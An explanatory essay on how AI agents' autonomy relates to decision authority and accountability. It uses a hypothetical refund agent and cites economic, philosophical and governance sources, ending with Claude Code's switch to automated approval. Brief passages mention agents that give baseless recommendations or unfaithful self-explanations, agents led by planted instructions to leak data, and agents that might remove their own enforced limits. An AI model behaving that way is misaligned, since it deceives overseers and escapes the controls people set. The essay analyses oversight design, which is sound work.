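# Supervised and autonomous AI deployment: who decides and who answers for the decision

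## What it means to hold decision authority and to be accountable

In supervised deployment, a person approves an AI system's actions, or watches them and can step in before they do harm. In autonomous deployment, the system acts first, and people later see all of the results, a sample of them, or none. The choice matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or moving money. Decision authority is the power to settle what happens. Accountability is the obligation to explain the result to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In an ordinary office, the clerk who makes a decision is usually also the one whom a manager can call in to explain it. When software makes the decision, authority and accountability can more easily fall to different parties.

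Suppose an online shop receives a thousand refund requests a month. An AI agent reads each request, checks the order and the courier's tracking record, and proposes to pay or refuse. The shop can have an employee approve or reject every proposal before any payment is made. It can also let the agent pay after a delay of a few minutes, while an employee watches the queue and can halt a payment. Or it can let the agent pay immediately, with no human review until the accounts department checks the totals at the end of the month. The first two arrangements are supervised deployment, and the third is autonomous.

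The software can be identical in each case. Its capability, meaning what it can do when nothing restrains it, stays the same when the shop removes the approval step. Its autonomy, meaning how far a deployed system acts without human involvement, goes up. Permission is what the deploying organisation allows, by policy or by technical access, and the two often disagree: the shop's rules may cap refunds at £50 while the payment account behind the agent accepts any sum up to £5,000. Capability, autonomy and permission can vary quite separately. A very capable model without access to the payment account can only advise. A twenty-line script that refunds every claim under £10 has almost no capability and complete autonomy. (Researchers have proposed scales of autonomy with many more steps than the refund desk needs.)

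The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The developer is the company that built the system, and it may know nothing about the shop's business. The employee with the approve button and the one who watches the queue are both reviewers.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs together and then retrains the system or redesigns the task. By this distinction, the month-end check can be a form of systemic oversight. An accountant who notices that the agent refuses too many claims from one postcode can fix next month's refunds, but she can no longer prevent the refusal that a customer received on the third of this month.

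### Formal and effective authority

However the shop runs its agent, it keeps formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. A manager may reverse any refund, rewrite the rules or switch the agent off, but may not use these powers in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. Effective authority means the same thing. They open with a chain of people who could say no but rarely do: shareholders with limited control over the board, a board under the sway of top executives, and executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

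The model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that all look alike until somebody investigates. The superior has probability E of learning enough to judge them, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. A superior who has the facts picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate thinks. A superior without the facts accepts the proposal of a subordinate who has them, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If neither has the facts, they undertake no project. So the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e.

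To use invented numbers for the refund desk, suppose the reviewer has time to examine one request in five properly (E = 0.2), and the AI agent finds enough in the records for an informed proposal nine times in ten (e = 0.9). Out of 1,000 requests, the reviewer settles 200, the agent settles 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720, and 80 wait for more information. If the shop doubles her queue and E drops to 0.1, the agent settles 810. If the shop hires enough people to raise E to 0.8, the agent settles 180. In all three cases, the reviewer has the formal authority to reject any of the 1,000 requests.

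The same model helps to explain why E might fall as AI systems improve. Let B be what it is worth to the superior to get the option she prefers, and let α be the probability that the subordinate prefers the same one. (This is the simplest version, in which the wrong option is worth nothing to her but does no damage.) Before she counts the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

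and it follows that knowing the facts of a case, as against trusting the proposal, is worth (1 − αe)B to her. Say that a correct decision is worth £10 to the shop and that α, like e, is 0.9. A proper look at one request is then worth £1.90. Improve the agent until both figures reach 0.99, and the look is worth 20p, while the reviewer's time costs what it always did. A shop that compares the two will cut back on reviewing, and on these assumptions it will be right to.

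That conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Mistakes at a refund desk are small. Where one bad decision could be ruinous, the average outcome is a poor guide, and Aghion and Tirole treat such cases separately. In one variant of their model, one option would lose money for the superior, and she approves a proposal only after the subordinate has given her evidence she can verify that rules that option out. Similarly, if an agent has to attach the courier's record to each proposal, a reviewer can check the one fact that would make approval a serious error without redoing the work.

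Several conditions shift effective authority from a superior to her subordinates without any change in the rules. A superior with too many subordinates cannot inform herself about each. Urgency also shifts authority, because she does better to approve at once, without checking, if the subordinate's preferences are close enough to hers. Reviewing decisions after the event weakens her authority too, because she will reverse a decision only when letting it stand would do more harm than reversing it. If it costs the shop £15 in staff time and goodwill to recover a payment, a mistaken refund of £12 stands. These conditions largely apply to AI agents as well, because they are fast, handle a great many cases at once, and often act before anyone has looked.

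Other parts of Aghion and Tirole's model do not carry over to AI agents. Their subordinate leans towards projects that bring him perks, advance his career or spare him effort. He also investigates less when he expects his superior to overrule him, which gives the superior a reason to interfere less. The best-run firm in the model even overloads its managers, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. An AI agent has no career and no private benefit of the ordinary kind. The refund agent presumably searches the tracking records just as thoroughly whether its reviewer is strict or absent. If so, the model's main argument for leaving subordinates alone no longer applies, and the remaining arguments against checking are its cost and the delay.

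A subordinate with no private motives can still disagree with its superior. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the economists' vocabulary of delegation but replaces divergent interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that the system may have acquired dispositions, in training or later, that depart from what its user wants. So α can still be well below 1. One standard remedy in the 1997 model is to raise a subordinate's pay until he recommends what the employer would have chosen. That remedy doesn't work on a refund agent, so someone has to change its training, instructions or permissions instead.

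The subordinate in the model admits when he knows nothing, because a wrong guess could hurt him badly, but a language model can produce a fluent recommendation without any basis for it. If it does, the agent also settles the 80 requests that should have waited, for a total of 800 instead of 720, and the reviewer cannot easily tell which recommendations were guesses.

Aghion and Tirole suggest ways for an outsider to find out who really decides. One is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Software makes the count easy because it records every click, but the result is hard to interpret. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in a hundred may be working with an excellent agent, or may not be reading the proposals. Telling these apart requires an estimate of E, and developers of coding tools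 have begun to publish relevant figures.

### What an account requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability in the narrow sense as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote the definition for the institutions of the European Union, but it applies equally well to a shop. A forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a parliament. Consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but Bovens holds that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

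This rules out some things that people often call accountability. A complete log of every refund provides transparency, which a forum needs, but someone must still answer the forum's questions. A stop button is a form of control, which for Bovens covers every way of directing behaviour, including orders and rules given beforehand, while accountability concerns past conduct. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty for it. The shop may owe a customer money even if nobody has explained anything, and the reviewer may have to explain herself to her manager when she owes no money.

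A forum also needs to find the right actor, which is hard in a large organisation. If the refund agent wrongly refuses two hundred people, many others have contributed. The developer trained the model, an engineer at the shop wrote its instructions, someone in finance chose the limits, a manager decided how many reviewers to employ, and a reviewer approved the refusals. Bovens, following earlier writers, calls this the problem of many hands, and describes organisational conduct as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top to account for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual on their own contribution, which is the fairest approach but needs the most evidence.

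British banking law tries to settle in advance who answers for a decision. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, the UK introduced the senior managers regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. Anyone taking a designated senior post needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of these responsibilities to ensure that someone is responsible for every important area. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of the area concerned, provided they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

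Every part of Bovens's relation is in place before anything goes wrong: a named actor, a forum with the power to question the actor, a standard of judgement and a penalty. The manager can be held accountable for a bad decision without having made it or known of it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 over the bank's botched move to a new computer system in 2018. A supplier had done much of the technical work. In the regulator's view, Abarca had failed to make sure that the supplier was ready. The same reasoning could apply to a manager whose department hands loan decisions to an AI agent. Most deployers, including the online shop, are not banks and have no such map unless they choose to draw one up.

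If the refund agent itself is the actor, it can produce a fluent explanation of any length, but the text a language model generates about its reasons need not match the computation that led to the refusal. When a manager asks an employee whether she sees why a case mattered, he learns something from her answer and can correct her in the conversation. Baum and colleagues point out that talking to an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions.

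Sanctions work even less well on the refund agent. The shop can retrain the agent, narrow its permissions or withdraw it, and any of these may improve future refunds, but they are repairs rather than sanctions. Bovens notes that much of the value of accountability comes before any judgement, because people who expect to have to answer for their actions adjust what they do. The agent owns nothing, so it has nothing to lose from a fine and cannot compensate a customer. It also has no legal standing, so the customer cannot sue it. A company cannot be imprisoned either, but it has money, legal personality and directors who can answer for it. A forum must therefore seek answers about the refund agent from people and firms.

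### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

There may not always be someone who can justly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. The argument starts from the widely accepted condition that we may justly hold someone responsible only if they had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines. Users can learn from the operating manual how the device will behave, and control thereby passes from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

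Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns in use to answer for what it does. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. In another example, a rover on Mars learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound. Matthias adds that human supervision is often impossible, because the machine is too fast or has more information than its operator, and that society will not give such machines up.

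Responsibility depends largely on what one has to foresee. Matthias requires foresight of the particular event, and dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote because it does not guarantee against errors. But a shop that tests its refund agent and finds that it wrongly refuses two customers in a hundred knows that it will wrongly refuse about twenty of the next thousand, even though it cannot say which, so using the agent is a choice about those twenty. Matthias partly concedes this by allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. The claim that supervision is impossible also now fits some cases better than others. One of the original examples was a cancer-detection system for remote areas with no pathologist to check it. The shop had staff who could check refunds, but decided that checking was not worth their wages. In such a case,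 the deployer has partly caused its own lack of control.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias ran several problems together, and that learning is not the root of all of them. Bureaucracies could leave nobody to blame long before neural networks existed. They call the problem Matthias describes a culpability gap, in which harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They add three others. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to each other, as when a support worker does not know why the customer on the phone was refused. A gap in public accountability opens when a public body cannot explain a decision to citizens because the discretion has moved to technical staff or contractors, as could happen in a benefits office that used the shop's software. A gap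 in active responsibility opens when people who design or use a system do not notice, or do not care enough about, their duty to prevent harm, as when a manager looks only at the cost per request.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. A tool that displays the reasons for each refusal would help the support worker but leave the manager as inattentive as before. A law that makes the shop pay would compensate customers without helping anyone explain a refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of both technical and legal quick fixes. They also warn that when nobody can fairly be blamed, people may look for a scapegoat.

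In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents with complex automated systems, along with the media coverage of them, and found that responsibility tends to fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the outline of a session that Elish gave for EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in industry.

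Such a position can be quite ordinary, as the refund example shows. The reviewer lets through 720 proposals that she has not had time to judge. With α at 0.9, the shop would have rejected about 72 of them had anyone looked. The record shows her login beside each of these approvals but doesn't mention her employer, who set the length of the queue. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes the same problem among emergency operators, who may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control.

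So there can be a gap in responsibility and a surplus of blame at the same time. For the refund desk, an accountability gap occurs when a system in effect makes a decision and no person had both the power to prevent the outcome and the duty to answer for it. The reviewer has to answer for the outcome but has too little power to prevent it, while the manager who set the size of the queue had that power but may never have to answer.

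Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a "dynamic and flexible process", which suggests that our practices can adapt to new kinds of case. The law has long held people and firms responsible for things they could not fully predict or control. Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, keepers of dangerous animals pay for the injuries the animals cause, however careful the keepers were, and manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Aghion and Tirole report the view among legal scholars that a superior with the power to intervene should be liable when the subordinate cannot afford the damages. This reasoning also applies to software, which has no money to pay them.

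This reply seems largely right about compensation. The customer with the leaking kettle has a claim against the shop, and it would be odd if the shop could escape it because no human had read her message. Matthias's argument against responsibility is about control and fairness, and a society can decide who pays compensation without settling either issue.

But the comparison with employees is imperfect. When an employee does wrong, both the employer and the employee can usually be held to account, and the employee's fear of dismissal or prosecution helps prevent harm. If software replaces the employee, only the employer can be held to account. If the employer is a company, its owners bear any fine, and the person who removed the approval step may be unaffected. Liability also helps little where each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit, or where the legal test is what somebody knew or intended.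 And it leaves open how the deployer and the developer should divide the cost.

Baum and colleagues take a position between the two camps. A person who delegates to an AI agent could have taken precautions earlier by setting its purposes, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. On their view, this is enough to make her answerable for harm within the scope of her role, even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen the particular event. She owes an explanation, and she is to blame only if it neither justifies nor excuses her. The developer may be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. If anything, they expect too many answerable parties rather than too few. Their account handles Matthias's lift example well. As they acknowledge, it leaves open who compensates whom, and they restrict it to a single human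 supervising the system. When the deployer is a company, as is usual, someone still has to work out which of its people owes the customer an explanation.

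## Proposals for matching an AI system's autonomy to accountability

Scales of autonomy go back at least to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. They listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it, and at level 7 it acts and must then report what it did. At level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The shop's first two ways of running its refund agent correspond to levels 5 and 6, and the month-end check to roughly level 8, where the computer reports only when asked. The ten levels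 describe who does what but not who has to answer for it, and most of the later scales for AI agents omit this too.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user. To illustrate, they describe five ways that one agent, with the same model and tools each time, could handle a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

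At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code. A collaborator shares the planning, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's half at any time. A consultant gives preferences and expert advice when asked, while the agent plans and works for long stretches, and may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity log but can affect the work only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

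Since the model and its tools stay the same at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design choice, separate from capability. If autonomy simply grew with capability, a company could attribute the loss of human review to its supplier's new model. But a manager, an auditor or a court can ask the person who made a design choice to justify it, although the five levels do not record who that person was.

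Feng and colleagues suggest publishing an agent's level of autonomy in an autonomy certificate. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent never acts above a stated level. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one.

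Under this scheme the developer would have to explain itself to a body that could refuse certification, which is part of what Bovens requires of accountability. But the explanation comes before deployment and concerns only how the agent behaves. If the shop bought a certified refund agent, the certificate might confirm that the agent waits for approval, but it would not cover how many requests each reviewer gets or who answers to a customer whose refund is wrongly refused.

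It is also unclear how the outside body would test an agent. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. A standby user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a target score, and the least help it needs determines its level. They report no trial of the method, and it seems to measure capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A refund agent that never consults anyone and gets a third of its cases wrong would miss the target in the first round. It could not earn the observer level, although it would run at the shop with nobody involved.

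### Rating permission apart from capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) write as deployers in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work at ExxonMobil, which has reviewed its AI projects under a common risk framework for two years, and they wanted a procedure for deciding what each new agent may do. Companies already separate ability from authority when they require an employee to get a signature for work the employee could easily do alone.

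Their first scale rates capability. A C1 system recognises patterns when someone calls it, and a C2 system reasons well enough to advise. At C3 it can use tools to finish a task that a person has defined, and at C4 it can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. A C5 system could run an entire operation, such as a supply chain. Their second scale, the Allowed Autonomy Level, rates what the company lets the system do:

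- A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time and corrects any mistake directly.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice and people carry out every action, so a flawed answer does damage only through the decisions they base on it.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other means of limiting the damage.
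- A4, "mind on": people set the goals and limits beforehand and deal with exceptions, but do not approve individual steps. Some actions may be irreversible, and most failures come from mistakes in the design.
- A5, "mind off": people write the policy, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within it. Accountability rests with the organisation that delegated the authority.

A review starts with the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the autonomy level if it is not. An application that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. The rule behind the scale is that an agent should not operate above the level of accountability its organisation is prepared to accept.

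ExxonMobil uses two systems that illustrate the procedure. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because unchecked repairs can corrupt other data downstream. The second answers questions from engineers who otherwise have to review about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells. They rate it C3 and allow it A2, largely because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

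This ties autonomy to accountability more closely than the five user roles do, but the rule depends on what the organisation says it is willing to accept. In Bovens's terms, the actor sets its own standard and there is no forum. A company that doubts anyone will call it to account can accept a great deal. The A2 rating for the oil-field system also raises a problem, because Zheng and colleagues argue that an advisory role keeps accountability with the human decision-maker, who can catch a flawed recommendation, yet they also say that nobody can check the outputs against an external ground truth. The engineers have their own expertise and the software runs physics-based checks, but an engineer who has to sign for an answer she cannot verify is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

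### The refund agent on two scales

The two scales give different ratings to the shop's three ways of running its refund agent.

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each payment | Approver (level 4 of 5) | A3 |
| An employee watches the queue and can halt a payment | Between approver and observer | A3 |
| The agent pays at once, with a check at the end of the month | Observer (level 5 of 5) | A4, or A5 if nobody handles exceptions |

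The two schemes differ on whether it matters that the shop replaces approving payments with watching them. For Feng and colleagues it does, because the user now contributes less. On ExxonMobil's scale the level stays the same, since in both cases somebody supervises and can stop a payment. The five roles seem more informative here, because if the reviewer is away, no payments go out under the first arrangement, while all of them go out under the second. ExxonMobil's scale is more sensitive to who carries out the action. If the employee had to make each payment herself after reading the agent's recommendation, the level would fall to A2, though she would be making the same judgement from the same screen.

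Neither rating depends on how much the reviewer knows. The first arrangement is rated approver-level and A3 whether the shop has time to examine one request in five or four in five, although the agent in effect decides far more requests when the shop examines only one in five. These scales describe formal authority, so a company's ratings could stay the same for years while effective authority passed to the software.

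### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

A rating on a review form may also differ from what the software can do. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed autonomy by examining the program that surrounds a language model and connects it to tools. They studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five features as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two features concern impact (which actions the agent can take and whether it runs in a sealed-off environment), and three concern oversight (whether the order of steps is fixed, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing). Some scores follow from a single line of code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which score as lower, middle and higher autonomy respectively.

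Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. They found that eight could run arbitrary code and rated seven as never consulting the user. Developers had mostly kept the framework's default settings, so the people who write those defaults have considerable influence on oversight in products they may never see.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 0.30, for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers add their own tools, which complicate the review. Disagreement matters here because an agent's possible actions determine how much damage it can do.

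An inspector who read the shop's code could find that the program does not enforce the £50 cap on refunds, but she could not tell whether the reviewer reads the requests. A form marked "A3" would not show that the cap is unenforced. Cihon and colleagues hope that measuring autonomy will help organisations allocate accountability and liability, but all five of their scores concern what the system is technically permitted to do.

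Even if raters agree, their ratings may not predict harm, and Cihon and colleagues did not test whether they do. Feng and colleagues report no such test either, and Zheng and colleagues leave even the consistency of their ratings to future work. Testing this would mean rating many deployments in advance, counting the incidents that followed, and adjusting for how dangerous each task was to begin with. Without that adjustment, lower autonomy might appear to lead to more harm. ExxonMobil gives its oil-field system less autonomy than its data-repair system because mistakes about wells could be worse, so the system with the lower rating could easily have the more serious accidents.

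### Naming who answers

Some proposals start from the decision and the people involved in it. In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. They classify decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning the consequences of a wrong answer. They advise companies to automate routine decisions, which are low in both. For consequential decisions, which are clear but risky, software can act within limits set in advance while people handle exceptions. Exploratory decisions, which are ambiguous but have little at stake, suit experiments. For strategic decisions, which are both ambiguous and risky, they want executives to lead, with AI in support.

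Sebastian and colleagues' main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Its agents resolve over 60 percent of customer questions in its app, and some can upgrade a customer's plan or open a support ticket. Sebastian and colleagues class these decisions as consequential. The company's leaders ruled that an agent must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that rule to decide which exchanges need a person. The company introduces agents to small groups of customers first. Before an agent goes into use, it must have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer.

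Naming an owner identifies someone inside the company whom others can ask about a bad outcome, which the numbered scales do not do. This resembles a British bank's map of responsibilities, but no regulator is involved. Sebastian and colleagues do not describe an owner who had to answer for a failure, or what the penalty would have been. They relied on executives' accounts of their own companies, and partly on material that One New Zealand had approved. This is reasonable evidence of how companies say they allocate decisions, but it cannot show whether the matrix prevents mistakes.

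The matrix has two other weaknesses. It defines risk mainly by financial, operational and reputational damage, so the shop would probably class refunds as routine, because wrongly refusing one costs it very little, even if it costs the customer a lot. Decisions can also change type while the company keeps the same software, so somebody has to notice the change and reclassify them. One New Zealand's marketing staff began by using agents to draft content, which is exploratory, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which Sebastian and colleagues consider strategic.

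Similar ideas appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026. It advises organisations to allocate responsibilities across an agent's life. Under the framework, leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security staff protect it, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts with outside suppliers should specify each side's obligations. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Any penalties therefore have to come from existing law.

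Singapore's framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy. It also lists four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues with somewhat different boundaries. An agent that needs approval before making a payment can fall at the collaborator level, while the approver level covers cases such as payments above a set amount. The refund desk with the approve button would therefore rank lower on Singapore's list than on Feng and colleagues' list.

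In May, after feedback from more than sixty companies, IMDA published a revised version with advice relevant to effective authority. It advises organisations to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very quick responses may mean that people are approving without reading. Response times help distinguish a careless reviewer from one whose agent is excellent, since someone who approves in three seconds has not checked a courier's record. The shop could learn more by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many its reviewer catches.

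The revised framework includes examples from companies, one of which is Dayos, a seller of automation software. Dayos handed its internal IT requests to an agent after scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so its example shows that a company can apply such tiers, but not that it assigned each type of request to the right tier.

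Agents can also pass work to other agents, sometimes at other companies. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived, and the courier's agent asks a third system at the depot. If the depot's answer is wrong, the customer loses her refund because of a system that neither she nor the shop has heard of. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes that liability should follow the contracts back up such a chain. The courier would answer to the shop for the whole task, even if the depot was at fault, and could then seek compensation from the depot. Each party would check the work it had commissioned and pass a signed record up the chain. An agent could hand on only the access that the smaller task requires, so permissions would narrow on the way down.

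Tomašev and colleagues worry that responsibility will become diffuse over long chains of delegation. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and obtain fresh authority from a person. The first option works only if a person or company stands behind the agent, though they do suggest that whoever accepts a task should first deposit a financial stake. The second returns the decision to someone who may know nothing about the task. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against inserting human experts into a chain merely to absorb liability. They would demand more effort from the reviewer when a case is uncertain and leave her alone when it is routine, since constant requests teach people to approve without thinking. Their proposal is the most detailed of these on who would owe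 what to whom, but they report no trial of it.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

All these proposals leave some room for agents that act without review. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to rule out the most autonomous kind. They work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and they rank systems by how much control the model has over the running program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level it writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints.

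Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing, case studies and news reports, identified the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. A language model's mistake might first lead to the wrong tool, then spread through later steps, and finally produce something far from what anyone wanted. An outsider might plant instructions that make an agent leak confidential data, and then use the data against other people. Some benefits also grow, because a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks while needing less guidance. Mitchell and colleagues still judge that the risks to people increase with the control that users give up, and that complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems. They base this on a reasoned comparison, without accident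 rates at different levels of autonomy.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would allow exceptions where an agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse. They also define full autonomy differently from Mitchell and colleagues. A refund agent that pays without review is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, and it could treat a thousand customers a month wrongly before anyone checked. Mitchell and colleagues' ban would still not cover it, because it only calls a payment tool that someone else wrote.

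Coding agents pose the opposite problem. Tencent's CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's examples, can write, test and deploy software, like a system at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. By default it needs approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command, so Tencent has set its autonomy well below its capability, much as Feng and colleagues recommend. Whether such a system is fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense depends on whether the approval requirements hold.

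The design-choice view depends on the same thing, because a designer's choice matters only if the system cannot undo it. The approval step binds the refund agent as long as the agent cannot alter the payment software. An agent that could run any code on the machine that enforces its limits might remove them. IMDA therefore advises companies to enforce approvals in the surrounding system where possible, and not only through instructions that the model may fail to follow. If such enforcement is reliable, there is little reason to ban an agent merely because it writes code. The case for a ban is much stronger if enforcement is unreliable, and a ban would also simplify accountability, since a forum would mainly have to establish who built the system.

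Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, object to a different part of the design-choice view. They studied regulated work such as public administration, and argue that choosing an agent's autonomy sensibly requires considering what the agent can affect. When people check less, they catch fewer errors, so the agent should be able to do less. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unwatched, and an agent that can change official records is acceptable if a person triggers each step. They think an agent that could change official records almost unwatched would face the highest technical and legal barriers. Their argument is based on reasoning about errors and legal duties, and they do not measure how much oversight a given action requires.

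They place payments at the top of their scale of what an agent can affect, because reversing one is costly. That puts the unreviewed refund agent in the category they consider hardest to justify, which seems harsh for a £12 refund. But their argument also gives the shop an alternative to keeping or removing the reviewer, which is to lower the limit on the payment account from £5,000 to £50. Each unreviewed payment would then put little of the shop's money at risk, and an auditor could later ask the manager who chose the limit to defend it. The limit would not help customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses, so the shop would still need someone with the time and authority to hear their complaints.

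## Claude Code's move from human approval to automated checks

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. It used to ask the programmer before every edit and every command. By default, a second AI model now makes most of those decisions. Anthropic also measured how well people had made these decisions, which gives a rough estimate of E, the chance that a reviewer knows enough to judge a proposal. In the refund desk example, the value of E was only assumed.

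Anthropic released the automated check, which it calls auto mode, in the week of 23 March 2026. It began as a research preview for the Team plan (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and users had to turn it on. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had pinned another setting. Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed the change on the day. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

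Enterprise customers originally had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. They no longer have to for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, which came out by early October. Administrators can turn it off for a whole organisation. Manual approval is still the starting mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for scripted runs, which have nobody at the keyboard. In the October announcement, Anthropic also promised to email Enterprise administrators before their default changes, but this appears to refer to the other Claude apps.

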